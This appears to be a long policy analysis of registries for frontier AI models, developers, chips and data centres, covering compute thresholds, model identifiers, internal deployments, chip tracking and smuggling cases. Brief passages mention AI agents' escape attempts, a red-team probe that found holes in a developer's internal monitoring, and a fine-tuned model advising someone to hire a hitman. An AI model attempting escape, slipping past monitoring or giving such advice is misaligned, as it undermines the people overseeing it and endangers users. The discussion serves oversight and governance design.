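New York's register will have no compliance record before January 2027, and the European database will have none until the postponed duties apply. The Illinois law has not taken effect, and California's has applied for less than a year. Canada's register has been public for about a year, which is long enough to see what departments left out of their first entries but not whether they keep them current. China and Britain have run their registers for longer, but neither has an independent count of the services and tools that should be registered, so more years of entries won't show how many are missing.

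| Register | What triggers an entry | What the public can see | Checks and sanctions | What is known of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, developers | Training a frontier model, with revenue above $500 million | Names of companies that have filed | No required check; ban on operating, $1,000 a day, and up to $1 million, then $3 million, in court | Not yet in force |
| China, algorithms and large models | Offering an AI service to the public | Six basic facts, in downloadable files | Official review; blocked launch, removal, fines | 5,822 entries in November 2025; coverage unknown |
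| EU, general-purpose models | Training with more than 10^25 FLOP | A list that the Commission must publish | Commission can designate models itself; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No measured rate |
| EU, high-risk systems | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Most entries | Duties postponed | Too early to judge |
| UK, government tools | Use in decisions that affect the public, or direct contact with it | Full records, searchable | No outside review, no penalty | Roughly 80 records by 2025; coverage unknown |
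| Canada, government systems | Development or use by a federal body | All 409 entries | Departments describe their own systems | 24.4% do not specify their data; coverage unknown |
| US, federal inventories | Current or planned use by a federal agency | Published inventories | Audits by the Government Accountability Office | 15 of 20 agencies had gaps or errors in 2023 |

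## Defining the model and deciding when an entry must change

A registry of AI models needs one rule for what counts as a model and another for which changes require a new entry. An official can compare a land register with a parcel's boundary, or a clinical trial register with the protocol that researchers write before the first patient joins. An AI model has nothing quite like these. Its core is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but developers keep changing the weights, copying them and building other software around them.

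### Where one model ends and the next begins

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, the name already covered eight models, as McKernon and colleagues point out. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights (also called parameters). OpenAI never released some of them, but by 2024 at least fifty models could be grouped under the same name.

Developers create multiple versions of a model, each with different weights. During training, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point, and go back to one if the run fails. Later they fine-tune the finished model for particular jobs, and they may also distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate its output.

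The amount of extra training is a poor predictor of how much the model's behaviour will change. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the example of a publicly available model that researchers fine-tuned on insecure computer code. It became good at writing insecure code, but it also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman.

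A product can also change while the weights stay the same. Developers surround models with software, known as scaffolding, that lets the models use tools, keep notes or pass work to other models. A model that could only write code can run it once someone adds the right tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train.

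### Two proposals for a model registry

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, is a co-author of both of the main proposals for a national model registry. The first is a short article and the second a detailed design:

| | Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | McKernon and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models qualify | Large generative models slightly beyond GPT-4 | Models that pass any one of several thresholds |
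| What developers report | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | The same, plus architecture, computing capacity, security, test results, uses and monitoring |
| When | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public release, then a check twice a year |
| Who can see it | The government, in confidence | Approved officials; the public can look up whether a model is registered |

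Neither proposal sets safety standards that a model must meet. Hadfield and colleagues would also keep the weights and training data themselves out of the registry, so a breach would expose only descriptions.

McKernon and colleagues suggest four thresholds. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if it was trained on at least 10^14 tokens of data (a token is a word or part of one), or if it has at least 10^12 parameters active while running. The fourth threshold is much lower, at 10^23 FLOP, but applies only to models that specialise in dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or have been shown to make such work easier. The first three thresholds were meant to exclude every model released before 2024 and include the next generation. Hadfield's 2026 article explains that the threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge rather than the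 start of danger, so on that view it isn't a mistake for the register to include a harmless model.

The fourth threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, a weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan identify in any rule based on such abilities. A developer that never tests whether its model helps with cyberattacks will never show that it does.

To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group versions into families. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the most capable version in its family by about 20% in size, training compute or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. To counter the temptation to put everything in one family, they would require every member to meet the security and other requirements that apply to the most capable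 one.

The 20% rule needs a fixed starting point. If each version is compared with the one before it, a developer could increase training compute by 19% four times in a row and never file a second complete entry, although

1.19⁴ ≈ 2.01

so the fourth version would have taken twice the compute of the original. Measuring from the last complete entry would close this gap. Measurement error opens another. The proposal accepts compute figures within 10% of the true value. A developer could report 10% too much for the old model and 10% too little for the new one, and the real increase could then reach

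1.2 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.47

or 47%, before the reported figures showed 20%.

McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration during training, as the United States does for drugs before clinical trials. They decided against it because early entries would lack test results and many models never reach the public. They accepted that a model could do harm before its release. This has since happened. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models behind the summer's cyberattacks, including an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had not been released. A registry that starts at release would have had no entries for them.

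### Which entries an outsider could check

The proposed fields differ greatly in how easily someone outside the company could find a false answer:

| What the checker needs | Fields they could check |
|---|---|
| Public records | Company name and address, model name, release date, licence, published documentation |
| Access to the running model | Types of input and output, main uses, scores on tests that others can repeat |
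| A copy of the weights | Number of parameters, much of the architecture |
| The developer's records or computers | Training compute, amount and type of training data, security measures, unpublished test results, monitoring |

Most leading developers keep their weights private, which moves the third row into the fourth for their models. All three general thresholds then depend on facts only the developer knows. A company that wanted to stay off the register could understate its training compute, and officials would have little to check the figure against unless they could estimate it from the chips. McKernon and colleagues want reported compute to match "an independent assessment" within 10%, but the assessor would need to see the developer's records.

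McKernon and colleagues expect officials to have trouble verifying descriptions of a model's architecture, which could encourage developers to be vague. They suggest requiring enough detail for an expert to tell the model apart from similar ones that perform differently. That would rule out the AI equivalent of "investigational drug", but an expert would have to read every entry.

Even the second row is less reliable than it looks. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a private model over the internet can't easily tell whether the developer has since modified it, or which model handled a particular prompt.

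### What a training-compute threshold misses

A threshold based on training leaves out computing that people use later, when they run the model. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The user has turned an unreliable model into a fairly reliable one by spending 20 times as much on running it, and its registry entry hasn't changed.

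Developers also train models to reason at length before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, outperformed other leading models this way. A few months later the smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, although its training probably took less than 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern models in use, suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute when it runs. These figures are illustrative, but they show how far below a threshold such a model could fall.

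Better training methods have a similar effect. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. After two years, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 FLOP with roughly an eighth to a sixth of that compute. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while larger training budgets would push many others over it.

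Distillation is harder to deal with because it is unclear which compute should count. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the compute of the larger "teacher" model, and warns that leaving out parts of development would let developers game the rules. But if officials added all of the teacher's compute to the total for the distilled "student" model, a start-up that trained a small chatbot on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have to register. If they added only the compute that produced those answers, most distilled models would stay well below the threshold. A registry could avoid this choice by asking any company that owns both models to name the teacher, whatever the student's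 compute.

Besides fine-tuning, California counts reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards its threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This covers much of the work that goes into reasoning models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list other items that a rule would have to settle:

- the compute that generates artificial training data
- work repeated after a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint
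- experiments that don't improve the model
- learning that continues after release

If states settle these differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state and not in another.

In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow, as long as governments update them. Ansari also considers them useful for a first screening. A crude threshold does less harm in a registry than in a safety law, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds it has to file a form rather than redesign the model. A low threshold could still waste regulators' time. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with few technical staff would spend it on models that don't matter.

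### Registering developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by basing the law on companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They expect the leading companies to change much more slowly than the leading models, and they expect legislators to find spending easier to follow than training techniques. Rules for companies can also deal with dangers that do not come from any particular model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

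Under their approach, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. This would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports similar worries about companies arranging their business to stay under California's revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer to the other main objection, that dangerous abilities may spread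 to companies too small to be covered.

A registry of companies would also tell officials almost nothing new, since by Ball and Ramakrishnan's own count only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Under the model registry described in Hadfield's 2026 article, business customers would have to check that a model is registered, perhaps each time their software calls it, so the government could stop a dangerous model from being used by suspending its registration. If only the company were registered, the government would have to suspend all of its models or none.

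The law could combine the two approaches by using company-level criteria to decide who must file, then requiring those companies to list their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose something close to this for the documents that describe how models should behave. Each public model would need an up-to-date document, but the developer could decide where one model ends and another begins. That discretion makes the rule workable but also gives the developer room to avoid it. California's rules for public reports on models carry the same risk because, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), developers define for themselves when they have modified a model enough to need a new report.

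### Models used inside the company

A registry that covers unreleased models needs something other than release to trigger an entry. The end of training is one possibility, but it would bring in many experiments that nobody uses again. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that carry out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A model counts even if customers can use it too, because it may have far more access inside the company than outside.

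California requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter, and the EU's code of practice requires a description of how models have been used. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what to disclose about these models. Their own list includes:

- whether the model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public one
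- how long it works without human guidance
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- roughly how many employees can use it

They suggest reporting test scores every 90 days or after a major update, whichever comes first.

These disclosures could tell competitors about a new model well before its release. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the details to regulators or auditors and either publishing only summaries or delaying publication. They think developers could do most of this work, since Anthropic has already published test results for its Mythos model before release and disclosed that staff used it widely during development.

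A developer can accurately describe a safeguard that doesn't work. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A form listing only which systems were in place would not have revealed them.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (August 2026) proposed that companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter. The cards would also cover internal use, including escape attempts by AI agents and the number of employees with access to the weights. Hadfield's earlier article left open whether a business that runs a downloaded model only for itself should have to check the model's registration.

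### What an identifier can prove

A registry needs a way to tell whether a model that someone finds is the one in the entry. A cryptographic hash identifies a model more precisely than a name, because a company can use the same name for different weights. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

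A developer could submit the hash of the weights when it registers and keep the weights to itself. If inspectors later obtained the weights, they could compute the hash and compare it with the registered one. A match would show that the weights had not changed since registration. It would not show how much compute went into the model, whether the test results were accurate or whether the model is safe.

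A hash mismatch shows that a model's weights file has changed, but not how much the model's behaviour has. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the hash but may hardly affect behaviour. Fine-tuning that removes every safeguard also changes the hash, so a registry could not tell the two apart from the hash alone. It would also need to record which model each version came from and what the developer changed.

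Customers who use a model over the internet never see its file. McKernon and colleagues propose digital certificates, like those that browsers use to check websites. A certificate can show that the registry approved an entry with a certain name, but not that the company is running the model in that entry. Ansari lists companies lying about which model they are running as one of the threats that regulators face. Ansari also rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production, but none of the 20 was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one person's judgments. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

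Systems built from several models may need their own identifiers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe an identifier for AI agents that, like a licence plate, would mean little to a stranger but would let the registry trace the person or company responsible. Because people can copy, split or merge agents, the identifier would have to record their ancestry. Each agent would also have a profile listing the models it uses, along with tools and permissions that a hash of the weights leaves out. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the European register has a related gap because nothing ties a system's entry to what the system does while running.

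### One developer, five models

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on AI. In January it releases a base model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It then releases two fine-tuned versions, one for coding and one for legal work, and a small distilled model. In September its staff begin using a successor that the public can't. The table counts the entries if the registry lists every finished set of weights, if it follows McKernon and colleagues' rules for families, or if it lists only developers:

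| Model | Training compute | Every set of weights | Families | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 × 10^26 | New entry | New family, complete entry | One entry for the company |
| Coding version | 2.1 × 10^26 | New entry | Name only | No new entry |
| Legal version | 2.6 × 10^26 | New entry | Complete entry in the same family | No new entry |
| Distilled model | 10^25 | New entry | Not required | No new entry |
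| Unreleased successor | 6 × 10^26 | New entry | Not required until release | No new entry |
| Total | | 5 entries | 1 family with 3 versions | 1 entry |

The first rule gives the fullest list but creates the most work. If it included checkpoints, and the developer saved one a day during a 100-day training run, that run would add about 100 entries. The family rule misses the most powerful model because nobody has released it. It also misses the distilled model, which used too little compute, unless tests show that the model helps with cyberattacks or another listed danger. If officials added all of the base model's compute to the distilled model's, the total would be 2.1 × 10^26 and the family would have four versions.

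The rules also differ in which later events would require an update. In this table the developer's duties are those that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose:

| Event | Every set of weights | Families | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight retraining of the coding version | New entry | New version name | None |
| A new tool lets the coding version run commands on customers' computers | None | Next twice-yearly check | Immediate report if the gain in capability or the risk is large |
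| The successor starts writing the company's training code | None, since it already has an entry | None | Immediate report if the gain in capability or the risk is large |
| Weaker security around the base model's weights | None | Next twice-yearly check | Immediate report if it seriously increases risk |

Listing every set of weights catches the retraining, which probably matters least, and misses the other three events. The developer rule can catch all three, but only if the company judges them important enough. A combined registry could have one entry per company, listing the models in use, their hashes and the models they came from. The company would update it when it starts using new weights, gives a model a new kind of tool or first assigns it a privileged task. An auditor could find each of these events in the company's records without having to judge how capable the model has become.

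Some developers would still forget or decide not to report changes, much as new landowners did once they had their homes, so the registry would also need regular checks. If unreported changes happen evenly over time and each check finds them all, an entry stays wrong for an average of half the time between checks. That is about six weeks with checks every 90 days, three months with checks twice a year, and a year with New York's two-year renewals.

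## Registering chips and data centres

Developers can copy, retrain or delete a model's weights in minutes, but the chips that trained it are harder to hide. Twenty thousand chips fill a large building and use about as much electricity as a small town. In some ways chips are more like land than like models, so the land register could be a better guide for registering chips than for registering models.

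### How chips resemble land

HM Land Registry can measure its coverage because it knows how much land there is. Factory output could serve the same purpose for chips. A handful of firms design advanced AI chips, and even fewer factories can make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that manufacturing is so difficult that nobody could secretly build a factory to make untraced "ghost chips" close to the state of the art. A government that knew how many chips the factories had shipped could subtract the number registered to find how many were missing from the register.

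Governments already collect some of these counts. A January 2026 rule requires companies that want to export certain chips to China to state how many they have shipped within the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A registry's total would become less complete if more chips came from countries outside it. China is building its own AI chip industry, and its chipmakers would have no reason to report to an American registry.

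Data centres resemble land even more closely. They don't move, and their builders usually need planning permission, a grid connection and often a permit for backup generators. The public records from this process can reveal a site before it has any chips.

### Chips move, and strangers can rent them

A chip can leave the country in a crate, and it usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained that a chip may go from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller to the final user. That makes four transfers. If the parties record each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance of a complete history is

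0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so about one chip in five would have an error in its record even if everyone were honest.

Renting is a bigger difference, because the user can change while the chip stays in its rack. A company on another continent can rent thousands of chips by the hour over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The register's entry for its location would be correct in both cases. Visiting the data centre would not show who is using the chip, whereas a buyer can find a house's unregistered tenants by visiting it.

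### A chip registry, step by step

Most proposals for a chip registry would track each chip from the factory onwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central database that would record each chip's serial number, past owners, declared uses and transfers between organisations or countries.

When a chip is made, the manufacturer gives it a unique number and enters that number in the registry. The number has to be part of the chip, because anyone can peel off a label. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treated the cheapest way to do this as an open question, but some of Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain a secret key, fixed at the factory, that lets a chip prove its identity to a remote computer.

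When a chip is first sold, its maker records the buyer and the destination. This is probably the easiest entry to enforce, since there are few makers and they already keep sales records.

**Resale.** A chip, unlike English land, is worth just as much to a buyer who never registers it, so the buyer has little reason to file. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes astray, which would give the seller a reason to file. In the earlier model, B for this update is the value to the seller of no longer being responsible. But the seller could escape responsibility by registering a shell company as the buyer. Sellers would take more care if they remained liable for buyers they had failed to check.

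**Confirmation of location.** A trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is no farther away than

200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

If a chip replies to a server within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of that server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometres away. The chip has to sign the reply with its secret key, or another machine in Singapore could reply in its place.

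IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that software alone could check chips' locations fairly cheaply, and recommends combining these checks with a central registry. Both are needed because the time a chip takes to reply shows roughly where it is, and that has to be compared with its registered location.

Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET judged five ways of locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and timed replies from the chips met all four criteria, while video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. But a chip that doesn't reply may be smuggled, broken or in storage, so someone still has to check in person.

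Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre's entry lists 20,000 chips and 1,000 of them (5%) are gone. If inspectors pick 60 entries at random and ask to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. If only 100 chips were gone, it would be 26%. Random audits are therefore good at catching the large diversions that matter most for training a frontier model, and much worse at catching a reseller who loses a few chips at a time.

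A registry that began at the factory would also miss every chip already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments identify existing stockpiles. This would be a first registration campaign like Rwanda's, except that some owners would be trying to avoid it. The paper also suggests restricting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and steering them towards cloud services, so that there are fewer owners to track. That would make the register cheaper to run but give the big cloud companies even more of the market.

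### What the smuggling cases suggest about accuracy

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is very uncertain because the statistical models behind such estimates start from detected smuggling. American prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which together give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled.

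EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes shipments whose paperwork appeared valid when they left the United States for Malaysia or Singapore. A register that relied on shipping documents would probably have accepted them. In another case, prosecutors allege that inspectors counted 2,107 dummy units after the real servers had gone to China. They also allege that a broker and others swapped serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, while a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty.

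These cases cast doubt on physical inspections, which CSET considers reliable enough. A smuggler can replace the boxes that inspectors count and the labels they read. Inspectors would learn more by choosing machines, switching them on and having each chip prove its identity.

People inside the supply chain may also be involved in smuggling. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. The prosecutors describe a manager at Nvidia as the central figure. A registry that relies on entries from makers and sellers therefore needs some protection against dishonest staff at those companies.

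None of this evidence gives an error rate, because investigators pursued these shipments for looking suspicious and did not sample at random. Nobody knows what share of all exported chips is at the location listed in the paperwork.

### Location bills and export rules in the United States

Congress is close to requiring part of such a system. The original bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require the Commerce Department to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply through facility inspections, their own attestations or timed replies. These methods differ greatly in strength. An attestation is just another entry by the registrant, so a rule that accepted it alone would add paperwork without verifying what the registrant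 reported.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but a later announcement fits his account. On November 30 the company said that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which mainly rent out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips for government audits (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If it works like other inventory software, CSET's security concerns would apply to it too.

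A House committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that this version mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. That omission matters because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill, along with two others on chip exports, to the annual defence bill. As of December 4, the chip security bill was not yet law.

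The Commerce Department has moved faster, issuing a rule on November 16 that requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely transit points for smugglers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) describes an exception for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if they meet reporting requirements. The exception could give the government records of where those companies send their chips. But a CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. If the exception depends only on where a company is headquartered,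 some of these firms might qualify.

The rule also covers remote use. Exporters need a licence if they know that their products will support a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold is

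12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% of full speed, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A customer would therefore have to split a frontier training run across a very large number of data centres to keep each one below the threshold, and the rule lets officials add up the capacity of linked sites.

### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

Banks have to establish who their customers are, and several researchers want cloud providers to do the same. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that would require these checks for customers who develop advanced AI, and another by Heim and colleagues to have providers keep records for the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The November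 2026 rule goes further by requiring data centres to check whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

A provider is well placed to answer some questions about its customers and badly placed to answer others:

| Question | What the provider usually knows |
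|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips? | A name and payment details, plus identity documents if it asks for them |
| How many chips, and for how long? | Exact figures, because it bills for them |
| Do thousands of chips work on one job? | Often, from network traffic and steady power use |
| What model and data are involved? | Little, unless the customer shares its files |
| Who ultimately benefits? | Little, if the customer resells access or fronts for someone else |

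The second row is the most valuable to a registry. The provider has a commercial reason to measure chip-hours accurately, and a customer who thinks the figure is too high will dispute the bill. Opposed interests like these keep land records accurate, but they are rare elsewhere in AI. Nobody has the same reason to contest the customer's identity, so the ownership check is likely to have the same problems as the Companies House register.

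Customers can also divide their work among providers. If one company rents 5,000 chips from each of four providers, none of them can see that it is using 20,000 in total. A central registry could add the records together, but only if all four providers used the same identifier for the company. Dividing a single training run this way slows it down, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between sites are much slower than those within one building.

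Identity checks work best for large, long contracts. Ansari points out that people who run finished models send huge numbers of small requests, often from software, and that monitoring each one would intrude on users' privacy. A registry meant to find training runs could avoid most of this monitoring by ignoring small customers.

### America's short-lived reporting duty

For about fifteen months the United States had the beginnings of a register for both models and computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports had to describe the companies' training activities, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests.

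Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order defined a large cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. It did not specify whether these were operations on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A company using the chips in the earlier example would reach the threshold with 100,000 chips if it counted 16-bit operations, but with 50,000 if it counted 8-bit ones.

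In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel leading developers to report. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required companies to report every quarter on activities above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer follow-up questions. The department estimated that the rule would affect no more than 15 companies.

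President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The government kept the companies' reports confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they were complete or accurate. The episode is therefore better evidence about durability than about data quality. The president could end this reporting duty alone, but only legislators or a court can remove New York's, because it rests on a statute. The federal duty also required only notification, and no bank, customer or journal had come to depend on the entries, so none had a reason to defend them.

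### Testing a model entry against compute records

Records of chips provide a second route to a model's training compute, besides the developer's own records. Suppose that a cloud provider's bills show that a developer used 20,000 chips for 90 days, and that each can perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed, a share called utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

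20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25

The result depends heavily on utilisation and on the number type:

| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 100%, the physical limit | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Leaving out the last row, the highest estimate is 3.3 times the lowest, and the range includes New York's threshold of 10^26. An official who didn't know the number type could not tell whether the developer had to file. All the estimates are well above the European threshold of 10^25, so the same records would settle the question there. (The 2023 American order would have required no report on this cluster, and perhaps none on the model either.)

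The model's own entry can narrow the range. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in 2024 to try this. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage of training. Dividing the number of operations by the chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, or about 35% of the chip's 16-bit speed. That rate is believable, so the two halves of the report support each other. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, but the rate was only 17% of the chip's 8-bit speed. An official who had assumed 40% of the 8-bit speed would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.3. The right-hand column of the table is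 therefore probably too high for many real training runs.

A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both sides of the record consistently, and if it rents its chips, the provider holds one side. If the developer owns its chips, the closest independent source is the chip maker's sales records, which show how many chips the developer bought but not how long it used them.

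A developer can also explain away a figure that is too low more easily than one that is too high. An entry of 10^27 operations for the 90-day run would be impossible. An entry of 2 × 10^25 would imply a suspiciously low utilisation of 13%, but the developer could answer that the chips had spent most of their time on experiments or on serving customers.

Checking that answer requires a log of what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple log, in which data centres record the type, size and project of each job, and concludes that an operator could probably fake it. The operator could, for example, make a single large job look like several small ones. More detailed records of training would be harder to fake, especially if inspectors could rerun parts of the work, but they would expose far more of the developer's secrets. I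 think the rough comparison is enough to start with for a domestic registry, because it would mainly be used to decide which few entries to audit.

### Counting data centres from outside

Independent researchers already estimate some of what an official register would record. The research group Epoch AI does this by combining satellite images with permits and company documents. The images can show the cooling equipment outside a building, and the amount of cooling indicates how much power the computers inside use. But Epoch AI has warned that when it knows only the number and size of the fans, the true cooling capacity could be half or double its estimate.

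Estimating the number of chips from a data centre's power capacity adds more uncertainty. Suppose the images suggest a capacity of 100 megawatts, and the true figure could be between 50 and 200. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, the building could hold between 25,000 and 143,000 chips. A permit that states the power supply, or an announcement that names the chip, can narrow the range greatly, so Epoch AI does not rely on images alone.

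Coverage is a larger problem than precision. Epoch AI estimated that its 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers covered only 10% to 20% of such machines' total performance worldwide. The largest new sites are easy to spot from above, but an ordinary data centre with a few thousand AI chips looks like any other. Outsiders also can't see who rents the chips. Their estimates are therefore most useful for spotting large sites missing from a register, and least useful for finding out how those sites are used.

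Estimates of electricity use are somewhat tighter. A study in *Nature Sustainability* found that America's very large ("hyperscale") data centres used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours over a year, or about 8 to 11 gigawatts on average, according to Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But these data centres also store files and run websites, so the figure can't be converted into an amount of AI training.

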